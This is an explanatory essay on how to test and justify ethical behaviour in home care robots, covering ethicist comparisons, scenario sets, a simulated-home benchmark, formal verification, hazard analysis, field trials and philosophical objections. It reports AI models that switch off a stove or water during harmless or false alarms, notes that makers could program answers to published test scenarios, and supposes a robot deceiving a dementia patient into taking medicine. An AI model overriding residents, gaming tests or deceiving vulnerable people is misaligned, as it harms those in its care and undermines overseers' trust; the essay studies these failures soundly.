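It is easy to test whether a robot tells Nora who gave it instructions. Someone changes a setting, she asks about it, and the tester checks whether the robot's answer is complete. Most of the dilemmas in her home have no single correct response. If she refuses a blood pressure tablet, one nurse might want to know at once and another only after three missed doses, and both could defend their choice. Ramanayake and Nallur accept that each of their scenarios may have several justifiable responses, and that the expected one can change with the policies of the place where the robot works.

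But nobody thinks the robot should tell a neighbour about the tablet or deny having sent a report. A tester can mark those responses wrong, but needs another standard for cases where reasonable people differ.

### Comparing a machine with ethicists

One way to test a robot's ethical behaviour is to compare its choices with an ethicist's. In the Ethical Turing Test, which Anderson and Anderson adapted from Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, an ethicist and a machine face the same dilemmas. The machine passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's.

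The test evaluated principles that the program GenEth had learned from example cases. Its 28 multiple-choice questions covered medicine reminders, whether to try again to change a patient's mind about treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists gave 140 answers in total, of which 123 (88%) matched the program's. Where the ethicists were divided, the majority always agreed with the program.

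The project's own ethicist agreed with GenEth on every question. The other four ethicists agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers (85%), with individual rates from 75% to 89%. This is well above the roughly 50% expected from guessing, since each dilemma offers two actions. But GenEth had learned from the cases in about 60% of the questions. When an outside ethicist agrees with the program on one of those, they are mostly agreeing with whoever supplied the original answer. Only the remaining questions test whether the principle works on new cases.

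Anderson and Anderson believe they could improve the result by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. That might clear up some misunderstandings, but it would also tell the ethicists which features to consider, and choosing those is a large part of the judgement.

The test also leaves out perception. The ethicists read a description and the program worked from scores for each duty, so neither had to determine whether the patient had swallowed the tablet. Matching answers also show little about the reasons behind them, since a program that had only stored the 28 answers would pass. In *A Lesson From AI*, a summary of work by Génova and colleagues, Wright (2022) similarly warns against treating ethics as neatly packaged.

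Ethicists can rate how acceptable a robot's response is, as two did for the rule-bending reminder robot. This method at least allows more than one response to pass.

### Sets of scenarios

A care home could also use its own policy as the standard. Ramanayake and Nallur developed their seven scenarios from the research literature and from informal conversations with care workers, older patients and relatives. They suggest that a care home test a robot on these scenarios before deciding to use it. The home would see how the robot resolves each conflict and judge whether that fits the home's principles, so the robot's behaviour wouldn't surprise anyone later. This avoids the need for one correct answer, but a care home with a bad policy would choose a robot that fits that policy.

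They also warn that a robot that can handle all seven scenarios has shown only a limited kind of ethical ability and isn't necessarily ethical. Developers might also use the list as an excuse to avoid their wider responsibilities.

Some simple arithmetic supports the warning. Suppose the scenarios were a random sample of the dilemmas a robot will meet, and it fails a proportion *p* of such dilemmas. The probability that it passes *n* in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still give it a 5% chance of doing so is

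$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If a robot passes all seven scenarios, its failure rate could still be as high as about 35%, at 95% confidence. A robot that gives three reminders a day gives about 1,100 a year, so a tester would need about 3,300 passes in a row to have similar confidence that it would make less than one serious mistake a year. Passing published scenarios is even weaker evidence, because the maker can read them and program the answers.

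A tester can learn more from each scenario by changing one fact at a time. If a person refuses a tablet, the robot should probably respond differently when the tablet is a vital heart medicine than when it is a vitamin. Changing only the person's surname shouldn't affect the response. A tester can detect either failure even if nobody knows the ideal response.

### Simulated homes

Running thousands of tests is only practical in simulation. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts six AI models in charge of a simulated robot in a house with cameras, alarms and other connected devices. The 20 tasks include responding to a fall alert and withholding the wrong pills. Several tasks start with the same alert but have different causes. A smoke alarm, for example, may be caused by an overheating pan, a pan already on fire, the resident's cooking or a faulty sensor.

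The researchers wrote the answer key as conditions in temporal logic. If the resident is just cooking, the stove must stay on throughout, and this must also be true:

$$\neg\,\text{ever}(\text{emergency services messaged})$$

Switching off the stove counts as a failure here because the robot could have looked first to see whether Nora was using it. That standard is reasonable, since turning off the stove while she is making soup overrides her for no benefit.

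The best model, Astra, passed 12 of the 20 tasks in each of two runs. Its overall score, which gives equal weight to five families of tasks, was 61.9%. The models' responses to smoke and leak alarms were particularly revealing. This table shows how often each model switched off the stove or the water:

| Model | Intervened in real hazards (of 6) | Intervened in harmless or false alarms (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
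| Astra | 6 | 8 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Sonnet 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4 | 1 |
| Luna 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 6 |

Astra and Luna intervened every time, whether or not there was any danger, so a test with only real hazards would have given them full marks for intervening. Gemma was much more restrained, but it made only one of the 20 emergency calls required in its main-house tests. Across all the tasks, 42 failed runs included a forbidden intervention and 16 lacked a required one. Separate figures are useful because an overall failure count gives spoiling someone's soup the same weight as leaving her on the floor.

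Results from one home may not apply to another. In ten further homes, Gemma passed 42.0% of the tasks ElMallah and colleagues gave it, compared with 60.3% for the same mix of tasks in the main house. It left the cooking resident's stove on in both main runs, but switched it off in seven of the eight new homes where they tried that task. A maker that tested only in its own demonstration flat could easily miss such differences.

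The simulation is also easier in some ways than Nora's kitchen, because it labels people and objects from its own data and pauses while the model computes its next action.

*AI-Assisted Ethics* proposes using simulation to compare designs before anyone builds them. Simulated people behave with some randomness, based on data about real behaviour, and interviews supply statements about what matters to those involved. The program then calculates how well each design complies with these values. A designer could simulate a year of refused tablets under two rules for reporting refusals to the nurse, then compare how many dangerous refusals she would miss and how many harmless ones she would hear about under each rule.

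According to *AI-Assisted Ethics*, simulation may be particularly useful in dementia care, where people may be unable to explain what they want. But that also makes their behaviour hard to model. A simulated Nora will hide tablets from the robot only if a programmer has thought of it. The results can show a trade-off that a design team had overlooked, but the team still has to decide which side matters more.

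### Proving how a robot chooses

Simulation tries some of the situations a robot could meet, whereas formal verification can cover every situation in a mathematical model. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) discusses formal verification alongside the Ethical Turing Test as a way to evaluate ethical machines. The robot's behaviour is judged against a written property, and a model checker searches for any case that violates it. Tools for SLEEC rules check written norms this way, and researchers have also used the method to check the part of a robot that chooses between actions.

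Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, checked a "consequence engine", a governor that predicts the outcome of each available action and puts human safety above the robot's. In their example, people are walking towards a hole and the robot can get in their way. They gave the engine four unnamed actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four outcomes: the human or the robot falls into the hole, or the human or the robot is in a collision. This makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four, and the model checker covered every one. One of the properties they proved looks like this in simplified form:

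$$\begin{aligned}\text{always }[\,&\text{selected}(a_1)\land\text{predicted}(a_1,\text{fall})\\&\rightarrow\text{predicted}(a_2,\text{fall})\land\text{predicted}(a_3,\text{fall})\land\text{predicted}(a_4,\text{fall})\,]\end{aligned}$$

The engine never selects an action that it predicts will end with the human in the hole unless it predicts the same outcome for every other action.

The proof takes the predictions as given, so if a robot outside Nora's bathroom wrongly predicts that she will be fine, it can wait there all night without violating the property. Dennis and colleagues also acknowledge that their engine treats an outcome as equally bad in every context. They consider this too simple for many situations, especially conflicts between privacy and reporting in the home.

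Dennis and colleagues also tested the engine in a simulated world of 25 squares. They couldn't prove that nobody would fall into the hole, because it was sometimes between the robot and the person. One of the two simulated people never fell in, and the other fell in about 72% of the time. In earlier experiments with small real robots, the rescuing robot had saved at least one of two "humans" in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their much cruder simulated world.

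*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* applies the same approach to a real Nao robot. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues proved three properties based on Asimov's laws for the part of its software that chooses between plans. The model checker tried every combination of sensor-based beliefs, so the proof doesn't assume that the sensors are right. It shows that the robot chooses correctly given its beliefs, which Bremner and colleagues describe as acting "for the right reasons", but not that those beliefs are true. In their laboratory, four cameras tracked reflective markers on the robots and objects, but Nora won't be wearing markers at home.

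The method also slows down sharply as the number of plans grows. Checking a choice between two plans took less than a minute for each property, but with three plans the researchers gave up after a week. When they added some assumptions, such as that plan A is safer than C if A is safer than B and B is safer than C, each check took about three days. The Andersons' later reminder robot has six actions to choose from. It therefore makes sense to prove a few narrow properties for a home robot, such as that the software never sends a report without recorded consent.

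### Looking for hazards in advance

EHAZOP can help people find properties to check that nobody had thought of. Menon and colleagues have a group apply seven guide words to each of the robot's functions: "more", "less", "early", "late", "opposite", "in addition" and "never". For instance, the group asks what would happen if the robot did something earlier than the user expected, or never did it at all. The group also applies the words to the robot's appearance and to how much the robot does without an operator.

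They tried this on Ari, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen, and gave it three functions. It would remind someone to take medicine, offer a video call when she seemed lonely, and suggest stretching exercises when she had been still for a while. They had time to analyse only the last two functions and Ari's physical design, and they didn't use every guide word. The group still recorded 21 hazards, although several were the same problem, such as loss of privacy, in a different function.

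Two hazards were missing from the British guide BS 8611. If the robot Ari repeatedly and wrongly inferred that a user was lonely, she might begin to doubt her own feelings. If it offered company as a cure for a bad mood, it might change what she associated with seeing people. Both hazards are subtle enough that a conventional safety review would probably overlook them.

The study shows that the method can produce ideas, but not that it would work with the people it is meant for, because the five participants were also the researchers. They acknowledge that this may have introduced bias. A list of hazards also doesn't show how likely or serious each one is, or whether the robot avoids it.

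The guide words are easy to apply to the medicine reminder that the group left out. If the reminder comes late, Nora may already have taken the tablet and take a second one. If it never comes, she may miss a dose because she has stopped keeping track herself. If it comes while her neighbour is visiting, the neighbour learns what she is taking. A tester could turn each of these into a scenario.

### Trials in real homes

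None of these methods shows what it is like to live with the robot. Researchers try out prototypes in care settings, but often to test usability, safety or social acceptance, according to a review cited in *AI-Assisted Ethics*. Acceptance is poor evidence of an ethical outcome, since Nora might find a robot humiliating and still accept it to avoid moving into a care home.

Some field studies have recorded ethical outcomes. In one, older adults said that a sleep mode made them feel more in control. In another, people who had lived with a robot were asked whether it was deceptive. These findings are useful for particular features, but a buyer could not use either study to judge whether a robot handles refusals well.

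A trial could compare two versions of a medication-reminder robot, one that asks once more after a refusal and then accepts it, and one that keeps asking. Each participant would live with both for several weeks, in random order. Researchers would count the tablets taken, left in the tray and hidden. They would also ask participants whether they felt able to say no, whether the robot had told anyone something they wanted to keep private, and whether it spoke to them as adults. The answers would measure perceived control, privacy and dignity fairly directly.

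Someone unconnected with her care should ask the questions, since she may not want to complain about the robot to the son who bought it. Her answers could still be misleading if she has got used to the nagging and no longer expects anything better. If she has dementia and can't answer reliably, observers could record signs of distress or resistance, as in the elderspeak research.

### Testing a reminder robot

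"This robot behaves ethically" is too broad a claim to test. A maker could instead claim that when a user with decision-making capacity refuses a tablet, the robot asks once more, reports only what she agreed to, sends the report only to the person she chose, and tells her the truth about it. No single method could support all of this, but a combination might:

| What the maker needs to show | Test | Evidence against the robot |
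|---|---|---|
| The design team looked for ways it could harm or insult her | EHAZOP with older people, carers and a pharmacist | A hazard that the team recorded but did nothing about |
| It never sends a report that she hasn't agreed to | Model checking of the reporting software | Any sequence of events that leads to such a report |
| It can tell a refusal from "later", and a taken tablet from a hidden one | Staged tests with varied voices, homes and background noise | More mistakes than a limit set before the tests |
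| It responds acceptably when people disagree about the best response | Ratings of unpublished scenarios by older people, carers and ethicists from outside the project | A response that most raters in any of the groups reject |
| She can refuse without pressure | A field trial lasting several months | More hidden tablets, or users who feel less able to say no |

The maker shouldn't combine these results into one score, because a high rating from ethicists can't make up for a report sent to the wrong person. The most dangerous mistakes also need the strictest limits. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) points out that lives may be at risk if a home robot gives medicine incorrectly or fails to raise the alarm. A robot that only reminds people to take their medicine can still record a dose as taken when it wasn't.

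The evidence applies only to the version the maker tested. If an update replaces the language model that interprets Nora's replies, the proof about consent may still hold, but the robot could start to interpret "I'd rather not today" as "later". The maker would need to repeat at least the staged tests and the ratings before installing the update in her home. After installation, a reviewer could compare a sample of the robot's logs with what Nora and her nurse remember.

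## Is it a mistake to give care robots moral rules?

Some ethicists would object to giving a reminder robot rules about what to do when someone refuses their tablets, even if the robot passed every test of those rules. Moral particularists doubt that rules can capture what makes an action right. Other critics want designers to make robots safe and leave moral judgement to people. Care ethicists hold that good care depends on qualities, such as attentiveness, that a robot may imitate without having.

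### Can anyone write ethics down?

The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1979 that a virtuous person sees what a situation requires rather than working from a list of rules. He thought that however carefully somebody tried to write down what she knows, applying the list mechanically would eventually give an answer she could see was wrong.

Jonathan Dancy, the leading moral particularist, denies that moral judgement depends on principles at all. His main argument, as summarised in PhilPapers' *moral particularism*, is that a reason for an action in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. For example, the fact that a prompt would help Nora remember something is usually a reason to give it, but it is a reason to keep quiet if she is doing a memory exercise that her therapist set.

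This view is more radical than Ross's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, Ross accepted general principles about prima facie duties but saw no use in looking for exceptionless principles about what to do overall. The Andersons' programs rely on those general principles, because in the programs each duty always counts the same way. Preventing harm, for example, always counts in favour of an action, and only its weight against other duties varies.

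The Andersons could answer that the prompt doesn't help Nora during the memory exercise, so it should get a low score for benefit. That saves the principle, but only because an ethicist has looked at the case and seen that prompting her would be unhelpful. Some of Dancy's critics also think that certain facts always count in the same direction, for or against an action. For instance, an animal's suffering always seems to count against an action that would cause it.

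Rules can also deal with awkward cases by including exceptions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* points out that principles commonly have exceptions, and that these often have exceptions too. SLEEC rules allow for both, as the curtain rule shows, but a particularist would reply that the list of exceptions never ends.

A robot, however, can distinguish only a finite number of situations. The Andersons' later reminder robot represents its situation as ten yes-or-no facts, so it can distinguish at most $2^{10}$, or 1,024, situations. Somebody could in principle write down the best of its six actions for each one. Anything that resists codification must therefore lie in what the ten facts leave out. McDowell's virtuous person would notice that Nora has not taken her tablet because she has just come home from a funeral, whereas the robot detects only that the tray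 is full. Adding facts helps, but each one doubles the number of situations. Thirty facts would give more than a billion, and the programmer might still have left out a relevant fact, such as a recent funeral.

The robot's limited range of actions matters more. A friend who noticed Nora's black coat might make tea, sit with her or ask about the funeral. A simple reminder robot can only accept the missed dose, ask again or report it, so the funeral matters to its decision only if it changes which of these is best. It might, since waiting an hour before asking again would be kinder. But a robot that doesn't take the funeral into account will usually be clumsy rather than dangerous. The same failure would be much worse in a robot meant to comfort her.

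A program that learns from stored cases still needs a formula for how similar two cases are, and that formula is a general rule about which features matter. Learning from cases may therefore suit particularism less well than it seems to, even though a practitioner can judge each situation as a whole.

Dancy also rejects the idea that people need principles to rely on one another. A review of his 2004 book *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts two imaginary people. Gerry is predictable because he accepts a set of moral principles, and Patty is predictable because she reliably assesses the reasons in each case. Nora may know a nurse like Patty and trust her completely. But Nora has no comparable experience of a new robot, so she has good reason to want it to behave like Gerry.

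This suggests a different justification for the robot's rules. If Nora has agreed that the robot will tell her nurse when she misses two heart tablets in a row, the rule only has to be one that she can understand and accept and that the robot can keep, even if it doesn't capture everything morality requires. That agreement need not be a mistake even if particularism is true of good human carers, though Nora will still need someone to talk to when the rule fits badly.

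### The dispute over artificial moral agents

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue that machine ethicists have given no good reason to build artificial moral agents. By this term they mean robots that reason morally about a situation without a person's input at the time, and about more than safety and security. They don't claim that ethics is impossible to program, but they call for a moratorium on selling robots that are claimed to have ethical reasoning skills.

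Two detailed replies followed. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate answers from eight authors, who often disagree with one another. *Making Moral Machines* (Formosa and Ryan) defends artificial moral agents for some purposes but not for every machine.

Machine ethicists often say that robots will inevitably enter places such as hospitals, where they will face moral decisions. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins agree that robots will enter these places but deny that anyone has to give them a moral role. For example, a therapy dog works in a care home without any moral reasoning. Corti, an AI system, listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but the human operator decides what to do.

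Fabio Fossa replies that Corti is a poor example because it doesn't act on its own. He argues that if a job requires moral judgement from a person, automating the whole job gives that judgement to the machine too, whether or not the designers think about it. Two of his co-authors agree with the critics about inevitability. Alan Winfield says explicit ethical agents are not inevitable, and Adam Poulsen thinks they will be needed only because there are too few carers.

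Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that preventing harm does not require giving robots moral rules, because engineers have always dealt with dangerous machines by making them safer. Nobody suggests teaching ethics to lawnmowers or lift doors, which have blade guards and sensors to prevent injuries.

Formosa and Ryan answer that safety isn't enough when a machine could do harm by failing to act, when it must choose between two people's safety, or when safety conflicts with another value. In their example of the last, a patient refuses medicine, and a robot designed only for safety might try to make sure the patient always takes it. Fossa imagines a more extreme case, in which a very ill patient of sound mind decides to stop eating and her robot keeps feeding her without ever physically hurting her. Many people would find this appalling, even though the robot is safe.

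Complex robots may do unpredictable things in new situations, so some machine ethicists want to give them moral competence to help them cope. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where such robots work. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but this does no harm because it only plays Go.

Robbins later developed this idea under the name "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, works inside a box, where it can't knock anyone over. Formosa and Ryan object that people can't put barriers around every useful robot. A reminder robot would be fairly easy to restrict, since a pill dispenser on the kitchen counter could do most of the same tasks. But the dispenser's maker would still have to decide whether it alerts anyone when Nora leaves a tablet inside.

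**They increase public trust.** Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether people are supposed to trust the algorithm, the designer or the development process. They also think it inconsistent to call robots unpredictable and then ask people to trust them. The defenders give this reason little weight. Formosa and Ryan conclude that it counts neither for nor against moral agents in general, and note that a robot that, for moral reasons, deceived a dementia patient into taking her medicine could reduce trust.

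Winfield doubts that ethical robots would be trusted more and says only field trials could settle the matter. He would rather an older person be able to ask a robot, "what would you do if I forget to take my medicine?", and get a plain answer. A robot with one fixed reporting rule could answer just as well as a sophisticated moral agent, and probably more clearly.

One argument for giving care robots moral rules is that a robot with such rules could prevent misuse by refusing to take part in wrongdoing. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that it is often unclear what counts as misuse, and ask what a robot should do when an older person at home requests a fourth glass of wine.

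The defenders' answers support their point. Formosa and Ryan think the robot should usually fetch the wine, because a relative normally would. Erica Neely thinks it depends on what the robot is for. A robot that only extends its owner's reach should fetch it, while one that the owner accepted to look after her health should probably refuse, unless she is receiving palliative care and the wine would lift her spirits. The Andersons, replying in the same paper, would have the robot refuse and contact the doctor if the doctor had asked to be told about heavy drinking.

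Moral rules can also be misused. Winfield reports that he and Vanderelst turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one by changing less than a line of code. An equally small change could make a reminder robot send every report to the wrong person.

One argument for giving care robots moral rules is that machines would reason about morality better than people, because they don't get tired or favour their friends. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that this assumes a known standard of moral truth, that good judgement may need emotions, and that people who hand over moral decisions may lose the skill of making them.

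Formosa and Ryan reply that a driverless car could consider moral reasons in the instant before a crash, when a human driver could only react. This argument doesn't apply to a reminder robot, because nurses usually have hours to think about a missed tablet. The robot's advantage is being in the kitchen when the nurse isn't. Poulsen compares the worry about lost skills to Socrates' fear that writing would make people forgetful. But a nurse who only hears about the refusals that a robot chooses to report may well get less practice at noticing when something is wrong.

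One argument for giving robots moral rules is that doing so helps us understand morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think that programming ethical theories reveals little about human morality, because people's moral reasoning depends heavily on emotion, circumstance and evolutionary history. Formosa and Ryan reply that the Andersons claim to have found a principle of medical ethics that nobody had stated before. The argument supports doing research, but researchers can do it in a laboratory without putting a robot in Nora's flat.

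### Nobody is in the kitchen

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are right that inevitability, trust and superior judgement are weak reasons to put moral reasoning in a reminder robot. But their alternative, leaving moral judgement to people, is harder to apply.

It works for Corti because an operator is already on the line. When Nora misses a tablet at nine in the morning, the robot can involve another person only by reporting it, and whether to report it is the moral question. People can decide this in advance, but then they have to give the robot their decision as a rule.

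A robot can follow that rule without reasoning morally. Alejandro Rosas argues that today's healthcare robots need only be implicit ethical agents in Moor's sense, with instructions of the form "if the facts are *p*, do *x*". "If she has missed two heart tablets, tell the nurse" is one such instruction. Rosas thinks a robot might need to reason morally itself if it had to make a patient feel cared for the way a friend would.

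Poulsen suggests combining built-in safety with some ethical decisions. His example is a wheelchair that lets an impatient user steer but takes back control when she is about to hit something. Putting safety first makes sense for collisions, but a robot that did the same with medicine could override every refusal that carried a risk. Somebody would still have to decide which risks Nora may take.

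The moratorium would make little difference to this. It covers only robots that are claimed to reason ethically, so a maker could sell the same reporting rule as a convenience feature. It might even discourage makers from publishing the norms they program into their robots. There is a good case for banning exaggerated claims about "moral" robots, but Nora also needs to know what the robot will do when she misses a tablet.

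### Can a robot care?

Care ethics starts from relationships and the needs of particular people rather than general principles. The political theorist Joan Tronto divides good care into four phases, each with its own ethical quality. Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care*, use her framework to review studies of robots. A missed tablet shows what each quality involves:

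| Quality | What a good carer does | With a missed tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Recognises what the person really needs | Finds out why it is still in the tray |
| Responsibility | Takes on the job of meeting the need | Makes sure that somebody deals with it |
| Competence | Does the work well | Knows whether a late dose is safe |
| Responsiveness | Finds out how the person received the care | Notices if the reminders upset her |

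A robot can do parts of each, such as detecting the tablet or looking up whether a late dose is safe. The objection is that it does so without caring whether Nora gets better. Tronto also holds that care is incomplete until the carer has found out how the other person responded to it, and a record of "reminder acknowledged" gives the robot very little information about Nora's response.

Yuan and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of humanoid robots in residential aged care, published between 2006 and 2022, all with interviews or other qualitative evidence from both residents and caregivers. In one study, a man told the robot he was worried about whether a nurse had given him the right doses of medicine, and its answer dismissed his concern. In the same study, a robot kept playing songs to a woman after they had brought back traumatic memories. Another robot's flashing eyes frightened residents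 at night. Some residents blamed themselves when a robot misunderstood them.

Caregivers often had to supply the attentiveness that the robots lacked. For example, when a robot's wrong answers confused residents, a caregiver answered their questions herself and had the robot play music instead, which cheered them up.

The robots also created extra work for caregivers. During the pandemic, caregivers had to push a heavy robot over long distances between residents' rooms because it couldn't get over doorsteps. Zora, a small humanoid, could hold a conversation only if a caregiver typed its words quickly and accurately. Group activities with it took two members of staff, one for the robot and one for the residents. Some caregivers compared a robot to another patient with dementia who needed constant attention. Some asked why their employer had bought robots instead of raising their pay.

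Robots could limit good care even when they worked. Caregivers who took residents with dementia on group walks normally chose the route and pace to suit how everyone felt that day. When a robot led, they had to follow its programmed route and speed. Robots also had benefits. One that monitored safety at night reduced caregivers' fatigue. One man appreciated a robot that greeted him by name every day because nobody else at the centre responded to him that way, which is also a criticism of the centre.

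These findings need some caution. The original researchers weren't testing Tronto's theory. Yuan and colleagues sorted their results under her four headings afterwards, and excluded purely quantitative studies and studies in private homes. Many of the failures were also technical. A robot with a current language model would probably give the worried man a more sympathetic answer, but that wouldn't get his tablets checked.

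The best reply to care ethics is that the robot doesn't have to be the one who cares. In Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons argue that a robot can behave well without feelings, but that it must recognise other people's feelings and that it is wrong to fool vulnerable people into thinking the robot has feelings. A simple rule could have helped the worried man: if a resident doubts his medicine, offer to fetch the nurse. Even though the robot would feel no concern for him, following the rule would soon have him talking to a nurse who could.

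The reply works only if there is somebody for the robot to fetch. It also leaves attentiveness mostly to people, because a rule can specify how the robot responds to a need it detects but can't make it notice a need that nobody listed.

### Designing for care

Van Wynsberghe's own proposal for building care robots, care-centred value-sensitive design, takes Tronto's qualities as the values a robot should support, but replaces responsiveness with reciprocity, the give and take between carer and patient. As Yuan and colleagues explain, designers first describe the setting, the care practice, the people involved and the type of robot. They then consider how the robot would strengthen or weaken each quality in that practice.

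Suppose a nurse brings Nora's tablets every morning. The nurse also notices whether Nora's ankles are swollen, and Nora tells her about the birds at the feeder. A robot would deliver the tablets more punctually, but the nurse would lose this occasion to check on Nora and talk with her. A care-centred designer might have the robot deliver the evening dose and keep the nurse's morning visit. Rules for what the robot should do when Nora refuses a tablet would not reveal this problem, because it arises even if she takes every one.

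However, engineers find the method hard to use. In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, Landuyt (2026) tried it at a commercial robotics company developing navigation software for the TIAGo robot. The aim was to make the robot move considerately around people. Landuyt thinks engineers are willing to build ethical robots but lack tools for turning values into technical decisions.

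Interviews with 19 engineers and caregivers showed that the two groups understood care values differently. Landuyt therefore drew up a hierarchy that translates each value into technical constraints. The original method also did not cover the stage when engineers write the software, so Landuyt added steps for recording technical trade-offs as ethical decisions. Engineers who took part said this helped them put what they already knew into a formal process. Their feedback is encouraging, but it comes from one company and from people involved in the project.

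The trade-offs can be very small. Navigation software often gives each possible path a cost and chooses the cheapest. In a simplified version,

$$\text{cost}=w_1\times\text{seconds}+w_2\times\text{interruptions}$$

Suppose the robot can cross the room in 10 seconds by driving between Nora and her neighbour, who are talking, or in 16 seconds by going round them. The direct path has a penalty of $10w_1+w_2$ and the detour has a penalty of $16w_1$, so the robot goes round only if $w_2$ is more than six times $w_1$. An engineer who sets $w_2$ to five times $w_1$ has decided that saving six seconds justifies interrupting a conversation, perhaps without realising that this was an ethical decision.

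Under van Wynsberghe's method, engineers still write moral rules, but they first work out what good care involves, and they may conclude that a person should keep the job. But the numbers in those rules may not transfer from one place to another. In Landuyt's study, 20 care receivers, caregivers and managers judged identical robot movements differently in different care settings, as Dancy would have expected. Before the robot starts driving around Nora's flat, somebody should ask her how much room she wants it to leave.
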